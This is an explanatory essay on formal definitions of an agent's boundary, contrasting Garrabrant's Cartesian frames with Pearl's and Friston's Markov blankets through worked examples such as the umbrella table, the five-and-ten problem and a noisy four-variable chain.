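# Cartesian Frames and Markov Blankets as Definitions of an Agent's Boundary

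## The problem of saying where an agent ends

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, and its environment is everything else that affects how those actions turn out. Economists, biologists and AI researchers apply these terms to people, cells, firms and robots, usually taking the boundary between agent and environment for granted. Two formal traditions try to define that boundary. Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in 2020, start from the options an agent has. Markov blankets start from statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once the blanket's state is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined Markov blankets for networks of random variables in the 1980s. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later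 used them to define the boundaries of living things, and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch developed his own version.

### No boundary comes with the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and acts on it only with the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. His brain is not in the game, and he never has to think about it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice is a fact about that environment, and her brain is made of the same sort of pieces as the table she sits at. Demski and Garrabrant call Emmy an embedded agent, meaning that she has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and change herself, and has parts similar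 to those of everything else.

Theory is much better developed for Alexei. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, gives a weight to every computable environment (more to those with shorter programs), discards the ones that contradict its observations, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it belongs to a more powerful class than any environment it considers. If a second AIXI is present, the first one's environment contains something uncomputable. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, the true environment then falls outside the class that AIXI considers, and any guarantee that assumes the true environment is in that class no longer applies. One possible fix is to stop giving actions a special status. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a variant, joint AIXI,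 which predicts its own actions by the same rules as its percepts, and reports both positive and negative results.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and treats the agent as a computation that the environment carries out through its own state transitions. In such a universe, the same laws apply to every transition, so they do not distinguish the agent's transitions from the rest.

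The boundary is also unclear in everyday cases. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, give the example of a corporation, which acts as one agent at one level of description and as a sales department and a finance department at another. A personal assistant may belong to both the sales department and the corporation and still be an agent herself. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on the observer's own commitments.

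### A theory of action needs one anyway

Decision theory makes it hard to do without a boundary between an agent and its environment. In its simplest form, it takes a function *f* from actions to payoffs and returns the action for which *f* is highest. Writing *f* down requires saying which facts are the action and which facts respond to it.

Emmy will take only one action. If she knows her own workings well enough, she can predict which one, and then every other action has probability zero. To find the expected payoff of an action she will not take, she would have to divide zero by zero.

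The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", and suppose P has a proof. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the 5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's own logic can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So the agent finds the proof and takes the smaller bill.

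Demski and Garrabrant consider the obvious fixes. An agent could stay slightly unsure of its own action, but then it may only be able to imagine acting differently as the result of a hardware fault, which would cause other damage too. It could instead force itself to occasionally try each action at random. This helps, but stealing once at random has different consequences from being a habitual thief, because an interviewer hiring a security guard might detect the habit.

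The five-and-ten problem looks trivial from outside. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this is because an outsider has already divided the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", and that making this division is most of the difficulty. The division also determines how much an agent's action affects. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, either can regard itself as controlling both robots or just itself, depending on what it includes in "itself".

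Sensing raises a similar difficulty. Suppose Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chances, and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she holds a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, Bob infers that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. To see that never showing is better, Alice has to consider what she would have done with the other card as well as what she does with the one she got. That presupposes a distinction between the card she sees and her way of responding to it. In other words, it presupposes an interface, the channel of senses and actions through which agent and environment affect each other.

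### Worlds, objects and states

Both traditions rely on a few mathematical tools. The simplest is a set of possible worlds. In Garrabrant's example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), a person may or may not carry an umbrella and it may or may not rain, which gives four worlds. A world can be described in as little detail as one likes, and these four leave out the colour of the umbrella.

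A partition divides a set of things into non-overlapping groups. A factorization describes every possible state as a combination of independent coordinates. The two are easy to confuse, but a world of two cells, left and right, each either on or off, shows the difference. Putting the left cell in one group and the right cell in the other partitions the set of cells. The world has four states: both on, both off, only the left on, and only the right on. Describing each state by "is the left on?" and "is the right on?" factorizes the states, because every pair of answers picks out exactly one state. The group sizes add up to the number of cells (1 + 1 = 2), while the numbers of possible answers to each question multiply to give the number of states (2 × 2 = 4).

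The factors in a factorization need not correspond to individual objects. "Is the left cell on?" and "Do the two cells match?" also form a factorization, because each pair of answers picks out exactly one state, yet whether the cells match is not a property of either cell. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, counts four factorizations of a four-element set. Three of them each use two of the questions "Is the left cell on?", "Is the right cell on?" and "Do the two cells match?", and the fourth is a trivial one that lists the four states without breaking them up. The count rises to 1,681 for the eight states of three cells, although the cells themselves can be partitioned in only five ways.

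An organism suggests a partition of atoms into those inside it and those outside. Garrabrant argues in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) that for a gene, a meme or an algorithm there may be no list of atoms to divide, and he prefers to factor the states instead.

### Probability, information and cause

We have not yet described how likely each state is. A joint distribution does this by giving a probability to every combination of values of several variables. For example, suppose a thermostat is in a room that is cold or warm with equal probability. Its sensor reads the room correctly nine times in ten, and a relay that switches the heating follows the sensor nine times in ten. The room, the reading and the heating have eight possible combinations. The probability of a cold room, a cold reading and the heating being on is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405.

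The state of the relay is evidence about the room, since the two agree 82% of the time. But to someone who already knows the reading, the relay adds nothing: given a cold reading, the heating is on with probability 0.9 whether the room is cold or not. That is conditional independence. Formally, X and Z are independent given Y when

P(x, z | y) = P(x | y) · P(z | y)

for all values, and one then says that Y screens off X from Z.

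Mutual information measures the dependence between two variables as the average amount, in bits, by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. The room and the reading share about 0.53 bits, and the room and the relay share about 0.32. Given the reading, the room and the relay share zero bits. If a draught from the room could trip the relay directly, this last figure would be above zero, and the larger it was, the worse the sensor would be as a boundary. Critch measures leaks in a similar way.

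A causal graph adds direction. Its nodes are variables and its arrows are direct influences, here room → reading → relay. Pearl showed how to infer such arrows from a joint distribution in many cases, but not in this one, because relay → reading → room fits the same eight probabilities. An intervention can distinguish the two graphs by setting a variable by hand, cut off from its usual causes, and observing what changes. If someone holds an ice cube against the sensor, the reading turns cold and the heating probably comes on, but the chance that the room is cold stays at 0.5. Someone who only saw a cold reading would rightly put that chance at 0.9. If the reversed graph were correct, the ice cube would make a cold room more likely and would not affect the relay.

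### Two definitions, four questions

A Cartesian frame is a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the possible world resulting from each pair. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once their values are known, make the variables inside the blanket statistically independent of everything outside it.

A Cartesian frame contains no probabilities because Garrabrant wanted a calculus of what an agent could do. A Markov blanket contains probabilities but no options because Friston, Da Costa and colleagues wanted to explain what must hold if a noisy physical system contains distinct things. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), they start from the system's equations of motion and argue that, since they have only a probabilistic description, the only separation available to them is conditional independence.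 *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) also uses a Markov blanket, to model the functional separation it assumes anything must have to exist in an environment. Critch's blanket is directed, with one part carrying influence inward and another carrying it outward, and it need only hold approximately.

Which definition is better depends on what it is used for. The two differ in how they handle boundaries that move, how they handle variables that exactly determine others, how they settle which of many possible boundaries counts, and how useful they are for making AI systems safe.

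It is hard to define an agent by a list of variables if the agent moves. If each variable describes a small region of space, a person who walks across the room leaves one set of variables and enters another, so a fixed list no longer picks them out. Cartesian frames are not tied to a place in this way, because Garrabrant does not assume that an agent is an object persisting over time. But he then needs to explain what makes it the same agent after it moves.

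Probabilities alone may not locate a boundary when variables determine one another. If the thermostat has a perfect sensor and a perfect relay, the room, reading and relay always agree. Conditioning on any one of the three then makes the other two independent, so we can no longer tell from the probabilities which one is in the middle. Garrabrant similarly objects that Pearl's method starts from a list of variables somebody has already chosen and, without data from interventions, lacks tools for variables that are nearly functions of one another.

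Both formalisms also allow too many candidate boundaries. Friston and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a blanket exists wherever some influence between states is missing or runs only one way, which happens in a great many places. Different Cartesian frames can also be defined over the same set of worlds. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that Pearl's blankets belong to a scientist's model, whereas Friston's are supposed to be boundaries in the world, and that the mathematics alone does not justify moving from one to the other. If they are right, something besides the formalism is needed to determine which blanket is the agent's.

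The most practical need for a definition comes from AI safety. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, lists eight problems that he thinks a better notion of boundary would help with. They include containment, which means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through a few restricted channels, and corrigibility, which means getting a system to cooperate when its makers correct it. He also wants AI systems to respect the boundaries of people and of humanity as a whole. For containment, an engineer has to know which channels exist and be able to tell when something has bypassed them. Respecting a person's boundary requires more, because the AI system, or whoever checks it, would have to find a boundary that isn't already marked.

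## A boundary as a set of options crossed with a set of circumstances

A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is an option open to the agent, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell holds the possible world that results from that option in that environment. Decision theorists often draw similar tables with payoffs in the cells. Garrabrant uses worlds instead, and asks how much one can work out about an agent from the table alone.

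Formally, let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function

A × E → W

where A × E is the set of all pairs made of one option from each side. So a · e is the world that comes about if the agent takes option a while the environment is in condition e. Mathematicians already knew this object as a Chu space. Garrabrant gave it a new name because he reads it as a description of agency.

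*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the members of A as ways the agent can choose to be, not as actions, and a single member can be a plan for a whole year. The boundary is only the choice of which facts go into the rows and which into the columns. The definition doesn't mention a body, senses, muscles or time. Inputs and outputs have to be worked out from the pattern in the cells, whereas Alexei's video game came with them.

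### What the agent can bring about

The umbrella example has four possible worlds: umbrella and rain (UR), umbrella and dry weather (UD), no umbrella and rain (NR), and no umbrella and dry weather (ND). The agent knows the weather before she leaves the house, so she has four options.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | UR | UD |
| No umbrella | NR | ND |
| Umbrella only if rain | UR | ND |
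| Umbrella only if dry | NR | UD |

A property of the world is the set of worlds where it holds. "She has an umbrella" is the set {UR, UD}, and "it rains" is {UR, NR}. Garrabrant calls a property S *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside S, meaning there is an a in A such that a · e is in S for every e in E. S is *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside S, and *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.

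Having an umbrella is controllable, because the first row lies inside {UR, UD} and the second lies outside it. Getting wet, which happens only in NR, is preventable by taking the umbrella, but it is not ensurable, because no row has NR in both columns. Rain is neither ensurable nor preventable.

She can also control a less obvious property, {UR, ND}, which is that her umbrella matches the weather. The third row ensures it and the fourth prevents it. Garrabrant does not treat the first two rows as her real actions and the last two as mere combinations of them. "Match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" could equally be the basic choices. "Umbrella" would then be the complicated policy of matching in the rain and mismatching in the dry, and the table would be the same.

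Whatever follows from an ensurable property is also ensurable, because a row that lies inside a set also lies inside any set containing it. Garrabrant sees this as an advantage over models that start from a list of outputs, because he doesn't have to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she utters. Each counts if she can ensure it.

### What the agent can observe

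Observation takes more work, because the table has no sensors in it. Garrabrant's answer is that to observe something is to be able to make one's choices depend on it. A property S is *observable* if, for every pair of options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option a that copies a₀ in worlds where S holds and a₁ in worlds where it doesn't. Precisely, for every e in E:

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e
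- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e

Let S be rain, a₀ "umbrella" and a₁ "no umbrella". The definition requires a row with UR in the rain column and ND in the dry column, which is the third row. If a₀ and a₁ are swapped, the fourth row meets the requirement. The four rows contain every combination of a rain cell (UR or NR) with a dry cell (UD or ND), so every other pair works too, and rain is observable.

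Without the last two rows, she can still carry an umbrella or leave it at home, but no row implements "umbrella if rain, otherwise none", so rain is no longer observable. The only observable properties left are the two trivial ones, one true in every world and the other true in none. In this formalism, her knowledge of the weather consists entirely of the conditional rows. In slides for an October 2020 talk, Garrabrant builds the four rows from two smaller frames, one for a rainy day and one for a dry day. Each has the rows "umbrella" and "none", and the agent picks one row from each frame, which gives two times two combinations.

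Suppose she looks out of the window every morning and can follow a policy of taking the umbrella only on wet days, but could never bring herself to take it only on dry ones. Her table then has three rows, and none of them implements the pair "none if rain, umbrella otherwise". Rain therefore isn't observable, although most people would say she sees it. Rohin Shah, who devoted an issue of his *Alignment Newsletter* to the sequence of posts, points out that one missing conditional policy is enough to fail the criterion. The definition best suits another case he gives, a neural network that we think of as "choosing" its parameters. If suitable parameters can make the network's output depend on its input in any way at all, then it observes its input.

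Two extreme tables show how much "observable" differs from "known". A powerless bystander has one row and four columns, one for each world. She controls nothing and observes everything, because a₀ and a₁ are always the same and her only option matches both. An all-powerful agent has four rows and one column, so she picks the world. She controls every property that holds in some of the four worlds and fails in others, but observes none of them. Garrabrant admits that this looks backwards, but argues that in a theory about choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition her choices on.

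### Why nothing is both

The two extremes are cases of a general theorem that no property is both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one option.

Suppose S is both controllable and observable, and pick any e in E. Since S is controllable, it is preventable and ensurable, so there are options a₀ and a₁ with a₀ · e outside S and a₁ · e inside S. Since S is observable, there is an option a that copies a₀ where S holds and a₁ where it fails. If a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then a · e = a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so no such S exists.

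The option a is a policy of making S false whenever it is true and true whenever it is false. Shah compares it to the sentence "this sentence is false". The proof requires at least one environment e. If the environment set were empty, every claim about "every e" would hold automatically, so an agent with at least one option would control and observe everything.

By the same reasoning, if S is observable, each column lies either wholly inside S or wholly outside it. If a column were mixed, one could choose a₀ and a₁ from that column and repeat the argument. So the environment alone must determine anything the agent observes. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the two-row umbrella table the weather columns are still unmixed, but rain is not observable because the table has no rows in which the agent's choice depends on the weather.

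Once the agent has left the house, she can see the umbrella in her hand, but she can't make her choice of whether to take an umbrella depend on whether she takes one. Garrabrant reads this as a hint of time in a formalism that has none, since what an agent observes has to be fixed "before" what she controls. To describe what she can observe after leaving, he moves the choice she has already made to the environment's side. This is one of several operations that change a frame.

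### When two frames are the same

If we add a fifth row to the table, "umbrella, carried in the left hand", and the worlds don't specify which hand holds it, the new row is UR, UD, the same as the first. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that two acts with the same outcome in every circumstance are the same act for the agent, and they treat duplicate columns the same way. Merging all duplicate rows and columns gives the *biextensional collapse* of a frame. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their collapses are identical except for the names of the rows and columns.

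How finely we describe the worlds therefore affects which options are distinct. Their example is an agent who may or may not ask for chocolate, in one of four situations:

| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Doesn't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

No two columns are alike. If we describe the worlds only by how much she enjoys the snack, with 2 for any fruit and 3 for chocolate, the first two columns both become 2, 2 and the last two both become 3, 2. The collapse then has two columns, "fruit only" and "fruit and chocolate". The difference between apples and oranges is lost, which is what we'd want if she doesn't care about it.

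Equivalent frames have the same ensurable, preventable, controllable and observable properties, because all four definitions depend only on which worlds appear where in the table. This makes the frame an unusual boundary, since it represents what is inside the agent only through differences between worlds. If the agent hums a tune in her head and the worlds in W don't include the humming, the frame can't represent it. To represent her thoughts, we have to include them in the worlds in W.

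Frames that aren't equivalent can still be comparable. For example, suppose a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, where a number shows how much she likes each result.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Before she discovers the country road, her table has only the first two rows. Garrabrant and colleagues relate the two tables by a *morphism*. A morphism from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for all a and f. That is, option a in environment h(f) leads to the same world as option g(a) in environment f. In the morphism from the smaller table to the larger, g sends each old road to itself and h sends each weather to itself. No morphism goes the other way, because the country road gives 6 in all weathers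 and no cell of the smaller table contains a 6. Roughly, a morphism from C to D means that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

### Factoring, loosely speaking

Garrabrant often calls a frame a way of factoring the possible worlds into an agent and an environment. A true factorization matches pairs of coordinates to states one-to-one. A frame doesn't have to, as Garrabrant concedes in a footnote to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. The umbrella table has eight cells but only four worlds, each of which appears twice. If we learn that the world is UR, we can't tell whether the agent took the option "umbrella" or the option "umbrella only if rain". Some worlds in W may also appear in no cell of a frame.

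Only the two-row table, where she can't respond to the weather, is a true factorization. In general, an agent with at least two options in a one-to-one frame can't observe any property that holds in some columns and fails in others. Suppose she has two different options a₀ and a₁, and can observe a property that holds in column e and fails in column f. Then she has an option a with a · e = a₀ · e and a · f = a₁ · f. In a one-to-one frame, each world comes from only one option, so the first equation makes a the same option as a₀ and the second makes it the same as a₁, which contradicts a₀ and a₁ being different. An agent with a choice can therefore observe such a property only if different options sometimes lead to the same world.

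What an agent can observe therefore depends on both the agent and how we describe the worlds. Suppose each world also records which of the four policies she adopted. There are then eight worlds, one per cell, and the four-row table becomes a proper factorization. Rain is no longer observable, although neither she nor the weather has changed.

Leaving details out of the worlds can have the same effect. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other either 6 or 3 of 12 points, and the responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. Like the woman with the umbrella, she has four policies. But if the cells contain only the two players' payoffs, the outcome (0, 0) appears in both columns, so by the column test she can't observe which offer she got. If the worlds also include the offer, she can. Anyone who uses a frame to say what an agent senses therefore has to justify the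 choice of W first.

### The case for drawing the boundary this way

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, written partly in reply to Critch, Garrabrant explains why he prefers frames. Any division of objects into an inside and an outside gives a frame whose rows are the possible states of the atoms inside and whose columns are the possible states of the atoms outside. But some frames don't match any division of objects.

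This would matter little if the world came already divided into the right objects. Garrabrant thinks it rarely does for interesting problems, and that any division we are given could be wrong. He also argues that starting from objects means starting with half the problem solved, but he grants that this argument is weaker than it sounds, because dividing the world into objects is a different kind of step from drawing a boundary around some of them.

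We can pick out a nation or an animal well enough as a physical object, such as the atoms of Canada, but genes, memes and algorithms have no physical boundary. For example, a program might run on two machines. In a Cartesian frame, the rows can be the outputs the program could give, the columns the ways the two machines could be wired to respond, and each cell the resulting behaviour of both machines. The rows are well defined, even though no physical boundary corresponds to them. Garrabrant adds the case of an ordinary organism that something in its environment is predicting, where the skin doesn't mark the boundary either. He forecasts that such "informational organisms" will become more powerful relative to physical ones, which would make frames the more useful tool.

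The point about genes and memes is a weaker argument against Markov blankets. Critch replied that he wants "boundary" to cover social boundaries too, which are hard to describe in terms of particles but can often be expressed as a blanket over more abstract variables. Garrabrant agreed with him about the terminology. The point therefore counts against defining boundaries in terms of atoms, which neither of them insists on doing. They still disagree about whether someone has to supply a list of variables before the search for a boundary can start. Garrabrant doubts that there is one true list, and would like to be able to use several incompatible ways of dividing up the same worlds.

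His argument from decision theory seems to me the strongest of the set, so it deserves a worked case.

Each column of a frame is the function from actions to results that decision theory needs. In the rain column, "umbrella" leads to UR and "no umbrella" leads to NR. To find out what would have happened if she had left the umbrella at home on a wet day, we read the "no umbrella" row of the same column. Choosing how to split rows from columns therefore determines all the counterfactuals.

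A frame for the five-and-ten problem has a row for each bill and a single column, and the cell in the $10 row contains $10 whether or not the agent ever picks that row. The frame has no probabilities, so evaluating an action never requires dividing by its probability. But the frame avoids the problem only because someone outside the agent has filled in the cells correctly. It doesn't explain how an agent reasoning about its own source code could fill them in.

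Because the umbrella table contains no probabilities, it is the same in a desert as in a rainforest, and someone can use it before having any data on how often it rains or what the woman usually does. The agent's side and the environment's side are independent in the sense that every combination of row and column is possible.

A drawback is that an agent can ensure something only if one of her options guarantees it in every circumstance, however unlikely. Garrabrant illustrates this by adding a third column in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born, so every entry in that column is "meteor". The agent then controls nothing, not even whether she has an umbrella, because none of her options prevents the meteor. She can still ensure that either the meteor strikes or she has an umbrella. Oddly, she can also "observe" the meteor in a world where she never existed, because all her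 rows agree there and any conditional policy is trivially satisfied. Garrabrant restores her controllable properties by assuming the meteor won't happen and deleting its column. Deciding which columns are unlikely enough to delete requires a judgement about probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities over environments to future work, and note that without them they cannot express even the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) takes a step in that direction. It gives each of several agents its own set of options and its own ensurable and preventable properties, and adds a weaker notion called manageability. An agent can manage a property if it can ensure that property when the other agents behave in particular ways with a given degree of certainty.

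### The objection from free choice

A frame starts from a set of options and assumes the agent can pick any of them. Critics can fairly object that this assumption is what most needs explaining. Emmy's brain follows the same laws as her table, and in a deterministic world only one of her rows would ever happen. The frame doesn't explain what makes the other rows options for her.

Garrabrant states this assumption openly, calling free choice among available actions his most fundamental building block. The later paper connects it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true if he pleases. Shah concludes that one can't apply a frame directly to deterministic physical laws, because it models what agency looks like from the inside. If we have decided to treat some part of the world as making choices, a frame describes that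 part's point of view. He warns readers not to expect a result that would tell them how to find the agents in a neural network.

He illustrates this with a deliberately silly frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if exactly one does, and cool if neither does.

| | Ice melts | Ice stays |
|---|---|---|
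| Traps sunlight | hot | neutral |
| Doesn't trap it | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer, and can prevent it from being hot. We work this out the same way as for the umbrella, yet nobody thinks the atmosphere is an agent. We can also swap the rows and columns of any frame. In the umbrella table, this makes the weather the agent, which controls whether it rains, and makes the woman with her four policies its environment. Garrabrant welcomes this symmetry, which means that having a frame is no evidence of being an agent.

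One commenter on *Boundaries vs Frames* used this to distinguish the two projects. On that reading, Garrabrant wants a language for making progress on agency in general, while Critch wants a condition that a system must meet to count as containing an agent. For example, a good language should be able to describe a gas in thermal equilibrium, even though the gas should fail a good test for agents.

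The reply works as a defence of the formalism. Arithmetic isn't defective because we have to decide what to count, and the theorem about controllable and observable properties holds whatever we decide about free will. The reply works less well as an account of where an agent ends. A frame records exactly what follows from a given boundary, including what the agent could control and observe, but someone has to choose the rows. For a woman with an umbrella, we choose them without thinking. For a system whose options nobody has listed, or one whose choice a predictor has already worked out, we'd need a reason from outside the frame to choose one set of rows over another.

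## A boundary as a set of variables that screens off the inside

An observer can find a Markov blanket from a list of variables and the probability of each combination of their values, without listing the agent's options. She can estimate the probabilities by watching. Pearl developed the idea as a tool for statistics. Someone predicting one variable in a large network, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, can use it to find out which other variables she can ignore.

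### Pearl's definition

Start with a collection of variables and choose one of them, X. A set S of the other variables is a Markov blanket of X if

Pr(x | s, r) = Pr(x | s)

for all values, where r stands for the values of every variable that is neither X nor in S. Anyone who knows S can then ignore the rest when predicting X. X can also be a group of variables, such as everything inside a cell.

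Blankets are very common under this definition. All the other variables together always form a blanket, since none are left to screen off, and adding a variable to a blanket gives another blanket. A minimal blanket is more useful. It stops being a blanket if we remove anything from it, and Pearl called it a Markov boundary. If every combination of values has some chance of occurring, each variable has exactly one minimal blanket. When some variables determine others without noise, a variable can have more than one.

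In a causal graph without loops, we can find a blanket for X from the arrows alone. It consists of X's parents (the variables with arrows into X), its children (the variables X has arrows into), and its children's other parents (co-parents). A blanket found this way is a structural blanket.

Co-parents belong in the blanket because knowing the value of a child can make its parents dependent. Suppose a heater runs exactly when a thermostat's relay is closed or someone has pressed an override button, and each of these happens half the time, independently. If we don't know whether the heater is running, learning whether the button was pressed doesn't change the probability that the relay is closed. But once we know the heater is running, three equally likely cases remain: relay only, button only, or both. The relay is closed in two of the three. If we then learn that nobody pressed the button,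 the relay must be closed. The relay's blanket therefore has to include the button as well as the heater.

### A noisy chain of four bits

The simplest model of an agent's boundary is a chain:

E → P → V → A

E is the external world, P is a sensory state, V is the agent's internal state and A is its action. Each is 0 or 1. E is a fair coin flip, and each later variable equals the one before it with probability 0.9.

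The first three variables are the thermostat's room, reading and relay under new names, so V agrees with E 82% of the time. Seeing V therefore cuts our uncertainty about E from one bit to

−0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.68 bits

This gives I(V;E) = 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits, as before. The new variable, A, shares only 0.20 bits with E.

P screens off V from E, as the reading did for the relay. This still holds if we also know A, so I(V;E | P,A) = 0. The inside and the outside are correlated, but the blanket accounts for all of the correlation. Knowing only the action is not enough, because V and E still share about 0.12 bits given A.

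A still belongs in V's blanket because conditioning on the blanket must make V independent of everything outside it, and V and A share 0.21 bits given P. By the rule for graphs, the minimal blanket is {P, A}, since P is V's parent, A is its child, and there are no co-parents.

### How the free energy principle uses blankets

This chain leaves out the effect of an organism's actions on its surroundings, which Karl Friston's free energy principle includes. Friston divides the organism and its surroundings into external, sensory, active and internal states. The sensory and active states together are meant to form the blanket. For example, the activity of a person's retina and the position of her eyes could mediate between her visual cortex and the location of a cup.

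Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, set out Friston's original model as a set of noisy equations. With the letters from the chain, they are:

- dE/dt = f₁(E, P, A) + noise
- dP/dt = f₂(E, P, A) + noise
- dA/dt = f₃(P, A, V) + noise
- dV/dt = f₄(P, A, V) + noise

Each function gives the average rate at which a state changes. The internal states V don't appear in the first two equations, and the external states E don't appear in the last two. So internal and external states don't affect each other directly, sensory states don't respond directly to internal ones, and active states don't respond directly to external ones.

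Suppose the system runs until each combination of states has a fixed long-run probability. Each blanket state then has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. If different blanket states have different most likely internal states, we can pair each of these internal states with the external state that is most likely given the same blanket state. For example, when sugar is attached to many of a bacterium's receptors, a signalling molecule inside the bacterium and the sugar outside might both usually be abundant. Someone who knew the pairing could estimate the sugar level from the amount of the molecule. Friston treats the internal state as encoding a "belief", meaning a probability distribution over external states, which doesn't require the bacterium to think.

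Variational free energy measures how well a belief q fits, given a blanket state b:

F = −log Pr(b) + D(q ‖ Pr(E | b))

The first term is large when the blanket state is improbable. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the true probabilities of the external states given b, and it is zero only when they match. In the chain, suppose we observe only that P is 1. This has probability one half, so the first term is 1 bit. The correct belief gives E = 1 a probability of 0.9, so D is zero and F is 1 bit. A belief that gives E = 1 a probability of 0.5 makes F about 1.74 bits.

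Friston claims that internal and active states tend to change in the direction that lowers F. A change in internal states can improve the belief, and a change in active states can make the blanket state more typical, as when a cold lizard moves into the sun. In a 2013 paper that Biehl and colleagues quote, Friston concluded that internal states "will appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference". By "appear", he means that we can describe the dynamics as inference, even if nothing in the system calculates a probability.

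Friston and colleagues define the boundary as a blanket because conditional independence is the only kind of separation their probabilistic description allows. An organism with a blanket can still interact with the outside, as it must to eat, but only through particular states. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". On this reading, the state of someone's stomach is inside her body but external to the brain states that track it.

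Blankets can therefore be nested. A cell's blanket includes its membrane. An organ made of cells can have its own blanket, and so can a person made of organs, with her sense organs and muscles as sensory and active states. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2018) argued that living things are organised this way at every scale, from single cells to whole people, and that an organism's statistical boundary can differ from its physical one and include parts of the local environment. This is attractive for a theory of agents because one definition covers both a cell and a person without making either the only real agent.

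In *Weak Markov blankets in high-dimensional, sparsely-coupled random dynamical systems*, Sakthivadivel (2022) sketches a stronger argument that any two distinct systems must have a blanket between them. If they mixed until their statistics were identical, we couldn't tell which of them a sample came from, so something must keep them apart. But two systems can have different statistics without being conditionally independent. If one quantity is always double another, their distributions differ, yet conditioning on an unrelated third variable won't make them independent. To get a blanket, we need some further fact about how the systems interact.

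### Blankets over states and blankets over histories

Friston's equations have no direct coupling between E and V. Whether this gives a blanket depends on what an observer knows about the blanket states. For a steady-state blanket, the observer knows only their current values, and E and V must be independent given those values in the long-run distribution. For a path blanket, the observer has a complete record of the blanket states over time, and the whole history of E must be independent of the whole history of V given that record.

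If the equations have no direct coupling between E and V, the system has a path blanket. Over a short time step, with separate noise in each equation, the probability of the next state is a product of four factors, one for each equation. The factors for E and P don't contain V, and the factors for A and V don't contain E. Multiplying the factors over all the time steps therefore splits the probability of the entire history into one part that depends on the histories of E and the blanket and another that depends on the histories of V and the blanket. This makes the histories of E and V independent given the blanket's history, as long as E and V were independent at the start given the initial blanket state.

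The division into sensory and active states is essential. If a single blanket variable responded directly to both E and V, it would be like the heater, and recording its value could make E and V dependent.

Missing coupling does not in general give a steady-state blanket. Suppose a blanket variable B is the result of a fair coin toss, repeated every second. Each second, V and E separately copy B's previous value, and each copy is wrong with probability 0.1. V and E never affect each other, but they agree 82% of the time, so they share 0.32 bits. B's present value is independent of its previous one, so V and E still share all 0.32 bits given B's present value, though they share none given the record of past tosses.

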